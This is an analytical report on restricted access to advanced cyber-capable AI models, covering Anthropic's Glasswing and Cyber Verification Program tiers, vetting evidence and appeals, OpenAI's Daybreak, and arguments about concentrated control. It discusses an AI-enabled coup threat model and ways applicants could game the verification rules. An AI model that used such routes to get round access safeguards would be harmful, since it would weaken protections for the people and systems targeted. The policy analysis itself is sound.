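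Admitting more people to Glasswing would therefore have helped some defenders much more than others. Another thousand bug hunters would mostly have sent more reports to the same overworked volunteers. Giving the volunteers the model is more promising, because it can write patches as well as find flaws. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, was at first sceptical of AI-written patches but came to regard some as "pretty good". Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a partner in the project, so he is not a neutral source.

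In October, Anthropic began offering to scan established projects itself, free of charge, and send the results to their maintainers instead of giving them the model. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), brand-new projects do not usually qualify, and the service is meant for those already able to keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers avoid being vetted for access to the model, but they have to check the reports. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of the reports he received. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity, so most of the time he spent on them was wasted. Curl is an unusually hard case, however, because so many people and tools have already searched it.

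### How far ahead the model was

The case for keeping Mythos Preview from the public depends on the model being much better than what people could already use. Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, flatly denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld details and said "trust us". Three days later, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review gives separate answers for exploiting flaws and for finding them.

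To measure skill at exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and fitted a trend line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released at around the same time, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. According to Epoch AI, some people had seen no difference between the two because several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others relied on tests that were too easy to separate the models.

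The best models had already nearly mastered every good test of finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at real-world results. Among 21 prominent organisations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, and a sudden increase in searching would raise the numbers even without a better model. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it, so that result only partly supports the sceptics. When curl's maintainers had their code scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that earlier AI tools had missed.

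Epoch AI concludes that the model was a clear advance at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage at finding them was uncertain, except that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. If so, restricting it was a better trade-off than either side admitted. The restriction kept the model's strongest advantage from attackers, while defenders outside the programme could do much of the searching with models already on sale. But those defenders missed out on the reduction in false alarms, which overworked maintainers need. The model raised fewer of them partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

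### The argument about concentrated control

Even if Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members well, one can object to Anthropic making the choice. Only a few companies can build a model like Mythos Preview, and they alone decide who else can use it. Nobody outside can review their decisions, and the restrictions don't apply to the companies themselves. On this view, a few private companies control which other organizations can repair their systems in time, while keeping a means of attack that hardly anyone else has.

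A year before Glasswing, the research group Forethought published the fullest account of why this might be dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. One of its three main risk factors is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might obtain AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup. Access can become exclusive when one AI developer gets far ahead of the others, or when a few insiders at a developer can use systems that their colleagues cannot.

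Mythos Preview does not fit this description. It excelled at one item on the list, and by Anthropic's account the most skilled humans could still match it. Glasswing matters to the argument mainly as a precedent for how companies will treat more powerful models. The essay *The coup that arrived early* says that Anthropic was not acting badly, but that Forethought's report offers no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from a dangerous concentration of access. A company doing either would cite security as its reason for limiting access.

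The number of companies with this capability can change within months. In April 2026, Anthropic was alone at this level of exploit development, but Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI only about four months behind, and AISI (2026) found that both companies' models were well above its earlier trends. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models follow the leaders by about eight months. So no single lead lasts long, but whoever builds the next leading model faces the same choice, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber in November. The critics' argument requires only the weaker claim that one or two companies decide who gets access at any given time.

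The US government evidently had some influence over who got access, so the claim that companies choose alone is only partly true. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House was asking the company for wider access in mid-April. Two weeks later, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the White House opposed a plan to give the model to 120 companies, reportedly because of a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied there was a shortage in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June it went on to admit about 150 organisations, after what it called close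 collaboration with the government.

Other governments had much less access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model early on. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic but no access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission tried for weeks to get the model and failed, as *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports, while OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the Commission's AI Office. One company could refuse a public authority that represents hundreds of millions of people, but a competitor could still supply that authority with a somewhat weaker model.

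The lack of outside review is the best-supported part of the argument. Anthropic gave no account of its refusals, and neither announcement mentions an appeal. Yet the company already allows outside checks on the flaws it keeps secret. For each flaw in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic has not altered its description. It could do something comparable for admissions, for instance by letting an auditor see the applications and publish how many succeeded in each sector and country. Ee and Kraprayoon favour restricted access but accept that it makes the developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into "AI haves and have-nots".

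The restriction did not bind Anthropic itself. The company used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and so came to hold a large collection of unpatched flaws. In May, it had 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. Somebody had to hold this information while the reports went out, and the company was using it to get the flaws fixed. But no customer agreement limits what Anthropic's own staff may do with the model or the list. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) similarly argues that safeguards for advanced models should cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

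### How defenders of Glasswing reply

Supporters of Glasswing can point out that Anthropic was never the only organisation with access to the model, because AISI, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Google and the Linux Foundation had it too. Any of them could have contradicted false claims about what it could do, and AISI published its own tests, which found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced systems with multiple stakeholders as a protection against coups. By that standard, Glasswing was safer than Anthropic keeping the model to itself. Zemlin adds that maintainers would get the tools free, so good security would no longer be limited to organisations with large budgets.

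But being able to use a model does not include a say in who else may use it, and members could lose their access. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the NSA's red teams, which attack systems to test them, lost the model in June because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The EU cybersecurity agency's invitation lapsed that month after the US government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits and stronger government oversight of AI developers, which sharing a model with selected partners does not provide.

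Another reply is that outsiders benefit without having the model. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, which would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it. The argument is strong for the members' software, and it explains why a short list of the right organisations can protect so many people. It is weaker for the roughly 4,460 open-source flaws still unpatched in November, and it doesn't apply to software that outside organisations wrote for themselves. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects on these grounds that restricting access has drawn money and attention away from strengthening everybody's systems.

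The most serious reply is that an open release would have given attackers the model at once. Criminals could have searched the same software for flaws on the same day as its maintainers, and they don't need to test a patch or wait for millions of people to install it. Epoch AI, which was sceptical of some of Anthropic's claims, still expected wide availability to force defenders to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison, who was left off the list himself, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

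This reply refutes the case for open release but not most of the argument about control. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* distinguishes the risk from a model's capabilities from the risk in who decides on access, and calls Glasswing a useful response to the first that adds to the second. A critic can accept every restriction Anthropic imposed in April and still ask for published criteria, reasons for refusals and an outside body to hear complaints. Setting up such a body takes time, and in April each week of delay would have shortened defenders' lead. That is a good excuse for the first 50 admissions but a weaker one for the 150 that followed two months later, when Anthropic could at least have published its criteria in full.

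At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation with members from government and industry might be the best long-term home for this kind of work. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of its own Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply, but Anthropic still decides who gets in.

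## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: what counts as proof of trust

### From one level of access to three

Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 with new classifiers that stopped risky security work in real time. The programme took in Glasswing's members six months later. Unlike Glasswing, it loosened the safeguards on models already on sale, and people who did security work could apply.

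The program began with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the activities that the classifiers block into two groups. Anthropic blocked activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everybody. It unblocked activities that help both attackers and defenders, such as exploiting a vulnerability, for applicants it approved. Applying was free, and the company aimed to answer within two business days. Customers whose prompts were not stored could not join, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the original application form.

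Applicants largely chose their own evidence. One, who runs the one-person software security newsletter AppSec Santa, applied in the spring after Claude refused to explain how a worm was stealing developers' credentials. The application cited published articles about the worm, and Anthropic approved it three hours and 27 minutes later. By September the process included a check of a government photo ID. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), by the German blogger van de Meer, describes that check, a form about the intended use, and a request for proof that anyone could look up. Van de Meer offered a blog and some public profiles, and was also approved. These are only two cases, and people whom Anthropic refused may be less inclined to write about it.

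In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in place of the single level. The table follows Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, responding to break-ins, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
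| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Plan needed | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data stay forbidden in every tier.

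All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, but differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. This is more generous to individuals than OpenAI's scheme, where a person in Daybreak Blue can use the newest flagship models only under standard safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

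Individuals lost some access, however. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one applicant received on September 2, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work as newly unblocked. Van de Meer applied for the same uses from a personal account. Since October, penetration testing has required Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals, so new individual members get a stronger model but can use it for a narrower range of work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in October, people who joined earlier keep their old terms on the models they were already using. Two researchers with the same record may therefore have different permissions because one applied in September and the other in November.

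Some people can benefit from these models without passing a check. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because an attacker can then try to steer it. Someone who receives only a finished patch poses much less risk. Business customers can therefore have Mythos scan their code and return findings and suggested repairs. The programme matters to people who need to give the model their own instructions.

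### What each document proves

For Defense Access, Anthropic checks who the applicant is and relies on the applicant's own statements for much of the rest. An individual shows a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.

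Red Team Access requires more promises, plus some documents. The organisation must attest that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also prove that its organisation has a real security programme, say who leads it and roughly how large it is, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and show some evidence of skill. A penetration testing firm instead needs only one of four credentials in its own name. A smaller firm with none of these can use a separate route, which requires every item on a different list.

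Anthropic doesn't explain what it thinks each document proves, so the table gives a plausible interpretation. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and it often credits whoever found the flaw.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| *In-house teams, one of the first three:* | | |
| Cybersecurity section of an annual report | Accountability: the company answers to shareholders and regulators | Almost nothing for a US listed company, which must publish one anyway |
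| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | Accountability: an outside auditor has examined how the organisation protects information | Audit fees and months of preparation |
| Paid bug bounty programme at least 12 months old | Some of both: the organisation pays outsiders for reports and has to deal with them | Rewards, staff time and a year's wait |
| Offensive security certificate, such as OSCP | Competence: one named tester passed an exam | Exam fees and often months of study |
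| *Testing firms, one of these four:* | | |
| Recent CVE credit | Competence, and a little about intent: the firm found a real flaw and let the public learn of it | No fee, but skilled work with an uncertain result |
| Listing as a CVE Numbering Authority | Accountability: the CVE programme lets the firm assign catalogue entries | No fee, but staff and a published disclosure policy |
| Full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams | Accountability to other teams, which have vouched for it | Fees, and sponsors among existing members |
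| Accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO | Both: an outside body has assessed the firm and can withdraw its approval | Fees, qualified staff and repeated assessments |
| *Smaller testing firms, all of these:* | | |
| Registration at least one year old | Weak accountability: a legal entity exists | A small fee and a year |
| Public information about its testing services | Very little | A website |
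| Two testers with offensive certificates | Competence | Two sets of exam fees |
| Redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | Some of both: a client has hired the firm | A client who will let the firm share it |

An in-house team can submit published research, a conference talk or its own redacted test report instead of the certificate, so demonstrating skill doesn't have to cost money. The CVE credit is the most interesting item because it has no fee, is hard to fake since the catalogue is public, and shows that someone reported a flaw they could have sold.

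Even so, none of these documents proves that an applicant means well. A person who reports one flaw may sell the next. Proof of skill certainly doesn't show good intent. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates" among the operations that Anthropic had shut down, and those students could presumably pass a hacking exam. A registered business with real customers may be no safer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names commercial spyware vendors among those who had tried to misuse Claude in the preceding months.

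Applicants must confirm that someone approves each test in advance. This requirement comes closest to addressing the real problem, whether the target's owner gave permission, but it is also the easiest to lie about because the applicant only has to confirm it. Anthropic relies on data retention to catch the lie later, and by default stores Mythos users' prompts for 30 days. Some customers who already had an exemption from storage may keep it in the programme. They probably negotiated it by contract, which an individual has no way to do, and it gives Anthropic less chance to catch them if they misuse the model.

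The documents make pretending more expensive, but the expense is about the same for everyone. An audit that a bank pays for every year anyway would take a large part of a two-person firm's income.

### Five applicants

The following applicants are invented, and the rules are those of early December.

A large bank already has nearly all the evidence it needs to apply for Red Team Access. Its annual report covers cybersecurity, its testers hold certificates and it can name their manager. Some of its testers may also test the systems that move money between banks, which Anthropic gives as an example of work for Specialized Access. For that tier, the bank must show that it is authorized to test these systems and say which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then reviews the application with the US government.

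Little is public about that last step. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also reports that Anthropic vets each member of the tier with the government. Neither the article nor Anthropic's help page says which agency takes part, what it looks for, or whether it can block an applicant Anthropic wants to admit. A Brazilian bank would also want to know whether American officials would judge it by the same standard as an American bank. In October Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, "both in the US and internationally".

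Glasswing's members entered the same tier, the most permissive one, without needing reapproval for the models then available. This is defensible, because Anthropic had vetted them once and had watched some of them use the model for six months. But Anthropic had picked these organisations itself, and a newcomer doing the same work has to prove a need for the tier and wait for a review with no target date.

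A small hospital qualifies for Defense Access as an operator of critical infrastructure. The tier is open to such operators whatever their size, according to *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026). The hospital needs its registration details, decent login security and someone to fill in the form. If it hires a firm to test its defences, Anthropic wants that firm to apply for Red Team Access, so the hospital doesn't need that tier itself. A two-day wait, though quick for an ordinary application, is slow for a hospital whose records criminals have just encrypted, and Anthropic's help page mentions no emergency route. The hospital would have to apply before it needed help, and a hospital with no security staff may not know the programme exists.

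The bug bounty hunter can also get Defense Access, since Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters among its intended users. The hunter needs a paid plan and a passport, and on Pro, the cheapest plan, Mythos is available only with extra usage credits. The hunter can use the model to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, but the rules don't define where checking a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins. Bounty programmes often call for a working demonstration, so the hunter will soon reach that limit and learn where it is only when the model refuses.

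The hunter might get around this by registering a company, opening an API account for it and having the next CVE credit the company by name. Anthropic sets no minimum size or age for a firm with a recent CVE credit, so someone ineligible as an individual could meet the written evidence requirement as a company. A reviewer might still reject a background check that the hunter ran on themselves.

Suppose two testers left a large consultancy in August 2026 to start their own firm. Both hold the OSCP, and the firm has a website and has finished one job for a client who is willing to be a reference. They meet three of the four conditions for small firms and must wait until August 2027 to meet the last one. A CVE credit would let them skip the wait, but the credits they earned at the consultancy apparently wouldn't count, because Anthropic wants the proof in the firm's own name. The proof must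 also be "recent", which the help page doesn't define. In the meantime, they can apply for Defense Access. Even with Red Team Access, they would need further approval before using the model on clients' systems, which is most of a testing firm's work.

The one-year rule presumably exists to stop people from setting up a company just to apply. It takes little effort to enforce and would stop an impatient criminal, but others can wait out the year or buy an old company that no longer trades.

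A 20-year-old student applying alone, with a paid plan and no published findings, is the hardest case to predict. Anthropic lists independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters as examples of individual applicants. It doesn't exclude students, but it asks applicants to describe their security work, and the rules don't make clear whether practising on deliberately vulnerable training machines counts. According to Claims Journal, the tier is for researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". The December help page lists no such requirement for Defense Access. If reviewers apply one anyway, the student would need a record before getting the tool that could help build it. The student might still have some help without access, because in October Anthropic still let everyone use its public models to look for vulnerabilities in their own code.

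The same student might do better through a university, which Anthropic accepts as an organisation. An administrator has to submit the application, and since Defense Access has no default limit on users, one approval could cover a whole class. Red Team Access fits teaching badly because its evidence lists cover in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams, but not courses in penetration testing. If the university's own red team were approved, it could add only members of the team named in its application, who would have to meet the tier's requirements on devices and background checks. Students outside that team would not get access.

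### The price of a stricter check

Anthropic in effect runs a light check for defensive work and a strict one for offensive work. Using the strict check for everything would probably stop more attackers but also refuse more honest applicants. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. The light check refuses 2% of honest applicants and stops 40% of attackers, while the strict one refuses 15% and stops 80%. The real error rates aren't public, and Anthropic can't fully know them because it can't count the attackers who get in and stay unnoticed.

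| | Light check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 40 | 80 |
| Attackers admitted | 60 | 20 |
| Honest applicants refused | 198 | 1,485 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 9,702 | 8,415 |

The strict check stops 40 more attackers and turns away 1,287 more honest people, or about 32 for each extra attacker. It is worth using only if the average extra attacker it stops would do more than about 32 times as much harm as the average honest person it turns away would have prevented. That is easy to believe for a tool that attacks power grids but much harder for help with reading malware, so the example supports having tiers.

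The ratio also depends heavily on how many attackers apply. If ten of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, the strict check would stop four more of them and refuse about 1,299 more honest people, or roughly 325 for each extra attacker stopped. A company that overestimates the number of attackers among its applicants will choose a check that is too strict, and it won't easily discover the error, because the people it wrongly refused look the same in its records as the attackers it stopped.

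Applicants who are refused can still use the public models. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for.

The 15% is an average, and refusals don't fall equally on all honest applicants. Suppose 7,900 of the 9,900 honest applicants work somewhere with auditors, certificates and a well-known name, and the other 2,000 don't. If the strict check refuses 5% of the first group, or 395 people, the remaining 1,090 refusals all come from the second group, which is 54.5% of its members. A reviewer with no prejudice against small firms or freelancers will still produce this gap by asking everyone for the same documents, because people without the documents look riskier whether or not they are. An overall refusal rate would hide the difference, so outsiders could see it only if Anthropic published separate figures for individuals,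 small firms and large organisations.

The strict check mostly removes attackers who can't produce paperwork, so the 20 it lets in are likely to be the ones with money and organisation behind them, such as a spyware company with an office and certified staff. If so, stopping 80% of attackers removes less than 80% of the danger. This is a reason to keep monitoring even the most respectable members, and to be careful about exempting them from data retention.

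### Challenging a refusal

In July Anthropic expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form. The December help page has no appeals section. According to the page, refused applicants can reapply after seven days, and this works best if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. This is better than OpenAI's August policy, which allowed neither retries nor appeals, but reapplying is not the same as having someone reconsider the decision.

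How much reapplying helps depends on why the first application failed. A reviewer who sees the same file again will probably reach the same answer, so a second attempt mainly helps applicants who can add or correct something. For example, a firm that sent a certificate in its trading name can send one in its legal name. But if the reviewer misread a valid certificate, the firm has nothing to add and has to hope for a different reviewer. If each review were independent of the last, an honest applicant would almost certainly pass the strict check within three attempts, but so would nearly half of the attackers.

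The applicant also has to know what was wrong. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal. In October it published five factors that might explain one: the nature of the organisation's work, whether Anthropic can confirm who it is, the legal environment it operates in, whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies, and the tier it applied for. By December the list was gone from the page. Better evidence can't change some of these factors. For example, Anthropic considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. A firm in a country where the government can do that could reapply repeatedly without learning that its location was the problem.

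Anthropic may also review, narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It doesn't use those words about admissions, but it warns that matching a row in the evidence list doesn't guarantee approval, so admission also depends on its judgement. Anthropic mentions no outside body on the help page that can overrule either kind of decision. The US government takes part in the original review for Specialized Access, so it can hardly serve as an independent appeal body.

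A company has good reasons to keep this discretion. An attacker who reads the small-firm requirements learns that it needs an old company, a website, two certified testers willing to lend their names, and a test report with the details blacked out, which makes the report easier to forge. If meeting the published conditions created a right to access, Anthropic would have to admit an attacker who met them. With discretion, a reviewer who notices that all the firm's supposed clients registered their web addresses in the same week can turn it down. If Anthropic explained the refusal, the firm would learn to spread the registrations out next time.

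Discretion also lets Anthropic act quickly. If a member starts using the model against a hospital that never agreed to a test, Anthropic should cut off the account within minutes, and a hearing would take far longer. And no list of conditions can anticipate every bad applicant. A spyware vendor might honestly meet every condition, and Anthropic would need another reason to refuse it, such as who its customers are.

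These reasons justify immediate suspension and secrecy about how Anthropic detects impostors, but not leaving an honest firm to guess whether it sent the wrong document or comes from the wrong country. Anthropic could tell the firm which of the five October factors was the obstacle without revealing how a reviewer checks references. It could suspend first and have a second person review the case afterwards. An outsider bound to confidentiality could read the whole file, including the parts that would help an attacker, and tell the applicant only whether the decision should stand.

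Anthropic has already accepted some of the risk of openness by letting anyone read its evidence list, which makes its programme easier to prepare for than OpenAI's. The remaining secrecy is harder on real firms than on fake ones, because a rejected impostor can soon reapply as a different company, an option real firms don't have.

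## Security companies that depend on the AI companies

A firm that tests its clients' security by breaking into their systems needs the restricted models more than most applicants do, because the standard models refuse much of this work. The companies that control the restricted models also sell security products, so the firm has to request one of its main tools from a competitor, and then ask for permission to use it on clients' behalf.

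### Supplier and competitor

In March 2026, OpenAI released Codex Security, an agent that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities, tests them by writing exploits in an isolated environment, and suggests fixes. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) reported that the release increased competition for traditional code-security vendors and rival AI labs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) reported that the tool could reduce demand for older security firms.

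OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* lists four additions to the company's range: a command-line scanner, a kit for building scans into other software, automatic checks on proposed code changes, and Daybreak Defense Factory, which runs scanning and patching remotely. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* calls the Defense Factory "the glue between your existing tools" and gives products from the security vendors Snyk, Semgrep and Tenable as examples. Customers could keep all three vendors, but managing the findings through OpenAI's system may make it easier to drop one later.

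Anthropic's competing product is its code scanner, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* says customers need an Enterprise plan and pay only for the tokens they use, with no platform fee. Until the end of December 2026, eligible customers also get up to two months of free use, capped at $25,000 a month.

This pricing is hard on a rival whose scanner also runs on Claude. Suppose a scan uses $1,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic charges its customer $1,000, or nothing during the offer. The rival pays Anthropic $1,000 for the same tokens and must charge more to cover its own staff. It can still compete by using fewer tokens, finding more flaws, negotiating a discount or giving the easy parts to a cheaper model. Free trials are a common way to launch a product, but Anthropic can put pressure on rivals this way without refusing any of them access.

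Security firms can reduce their dependence by using several suppliers. Escape, which sells an automated penetration testing product called Cascade, joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes in the same month. It chooses among leading and open-weight models for each part of a test, so losing one supplier would weaken Cascade but probably not stop it. Many other products don't need restricted access. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* names CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Wiz among the companies building Opus 4.7, a public model, into their tools. Firms depend most on the AI companies' approval when their work is offensive enough that public models refuse it.

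### Whom a member may serve

Approval for one of Anthropic's tiers covers security work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research. A member that wants to serve customers needs a separate approval for each service or product, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It divides these offerings into three kinds:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the customer receives only the finished work. Anthropic accepts applications.
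- In a constrained product, customers use something built on the model but can't direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only, and it must be able to store the data.
- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a tool that lets customers write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't accept applications yet.

The applicant must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the offering. A company that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

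OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak members resell access, embed it in products or use it in "customer-facing workflows". A firm that wants to do any of these must join its partner programme, the *Daybreak Defense Network*. Partners can offer product integrations with limited workflows and curated outputs, or managed services in which trained staff operate the model. Anthropic accepts two similar kinds of offering. To apply to OpenAI, a firm fills in an interest form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it considers the firm's work a good fit. Anthropic's rules are easier to plan around, because a firm can see in advance which kinds of offering qualify and roughly how long a decision takes.

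OpenAI's rules are also unclear for consultancies. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may only use Daybreak internally. A consultant who tests a client's server at the client's request seems to satisfy the first rule and break the second. It is safer to become a partner, as the testing consultancy TrustedSec did in October, though TrustedSec still said it would use Daybreak Blue and Red only "where approved".

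The table shows what the rules mean for different businesses that want to use the restricted models.

| Business | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy whose staff run the model and give clients a report | Yes, as a managed service | Yes, as a partner |
| Scanner that customers run to get a list of flaws and patches | Yes, as a constrained product | Yes, as a partner |
| Automated penetration test that customers start themselves | No | Perhaps, if OpenAI agrees to it |
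| Security assistant that takes any instruction from customers | Not yet | Unlikely, since partners' workflows must have limits |
| Platform offering the model to customers whom the AI company has vetted | Yes, on participating platforms | Yes, through Amazon's cloud |
| Platform offering the model to anyone who pays | No | No |

The last rule seems reasonable. Without it, an attacker could buy unrestricted use of the model through a security vendor's subscription and never face the AI company's checks.

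Automated penetration testing is a harder case. Customers might see only a finished report, but the product has to write exploits. That work falls under Red Team Access, and Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access. A firm could have its own staff run every test as a managed service, but it would lose the speed and low cost that make automation attractive. Escape uses its membership for internal research and engineering, which it says "feeds" Cascade. Such a firm can apparently use the restricted model to improve its product but must run the product on a different model.

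Anthropic has good reason to be careful, since a dishonest customer could point an automated tester at somebody else's website and receive a working exploit. To prevent this, the product could require customers to prove that they control the target, for instance by placing a particular file on the server. Anthropic could require this check for approval instead of excluding the whole category.

OpenAI's partner programme has grown quickly. It began in June with GPT-5.5, and ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* says that partners' customers benefit from the model while only the partners use it directly. In August, CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported 16 major security providers, including IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike. By September 3, OpenAI was reporting more than 35 products and services. A company with no security specialists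 can therefore get some of the benefit from a supplier it already uses. This also strengthens the suppliers OpenAI accepts, because customers who want the restricted models have a reason to choose them.

Security firms have to tell a competitor about their products to get approval. Anthropic asks what a constrained product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and validate their products. The AI companies need this information to judge the risk, and there is no sign that either has misused it. But neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's partner page mentions a rule that keeps the information from the teams building Claude Security and Codex Security. Such a rule would take little effort and would give smaller vendors more reason to apply.

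### What the restricted models cost

Access to Mythos Preview was expensive. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* notes that it cost five times as much as Opus 4.7, and that a thorough scan of a large company's code could use millions of tokens. The table shows what a hypothetical scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost at list prices. The totals are rough because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job.

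| Model | Who can use it | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted | $25 / $125 | $375 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted | $8 / $40 | $120 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted | $12.50 / $75 | $200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before its price cut | Public | $5 / $30 | $80 |
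| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | Public | $4 / $20 | $60 |

Anthropic launched the restricted Mythos 5 at the same price as its public counterpart, Fable 5. If Anthropic were restricting its models in order to charge more for them, the restricted version would probably cost more, so the equal prices are fairly good evidence against that motive, at least since June.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a price two and a half times what Sol cost before the reduction recorded in the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*. The difference may pay for special training and closer supervision of a small group of users. It may also reflect that these users have few alternatives.

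OpenAI also sets speed limits based on how much a customer uses and spends. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, customers can process 500,000 tokens a minute at the lowest paid level and 40 million at the highest. Such limits help share out scarce computing power, but they also let a bigger spender process tokens up to 80 times as fast as another firm that passed the same vetting.

### Acceptance as an advertisement

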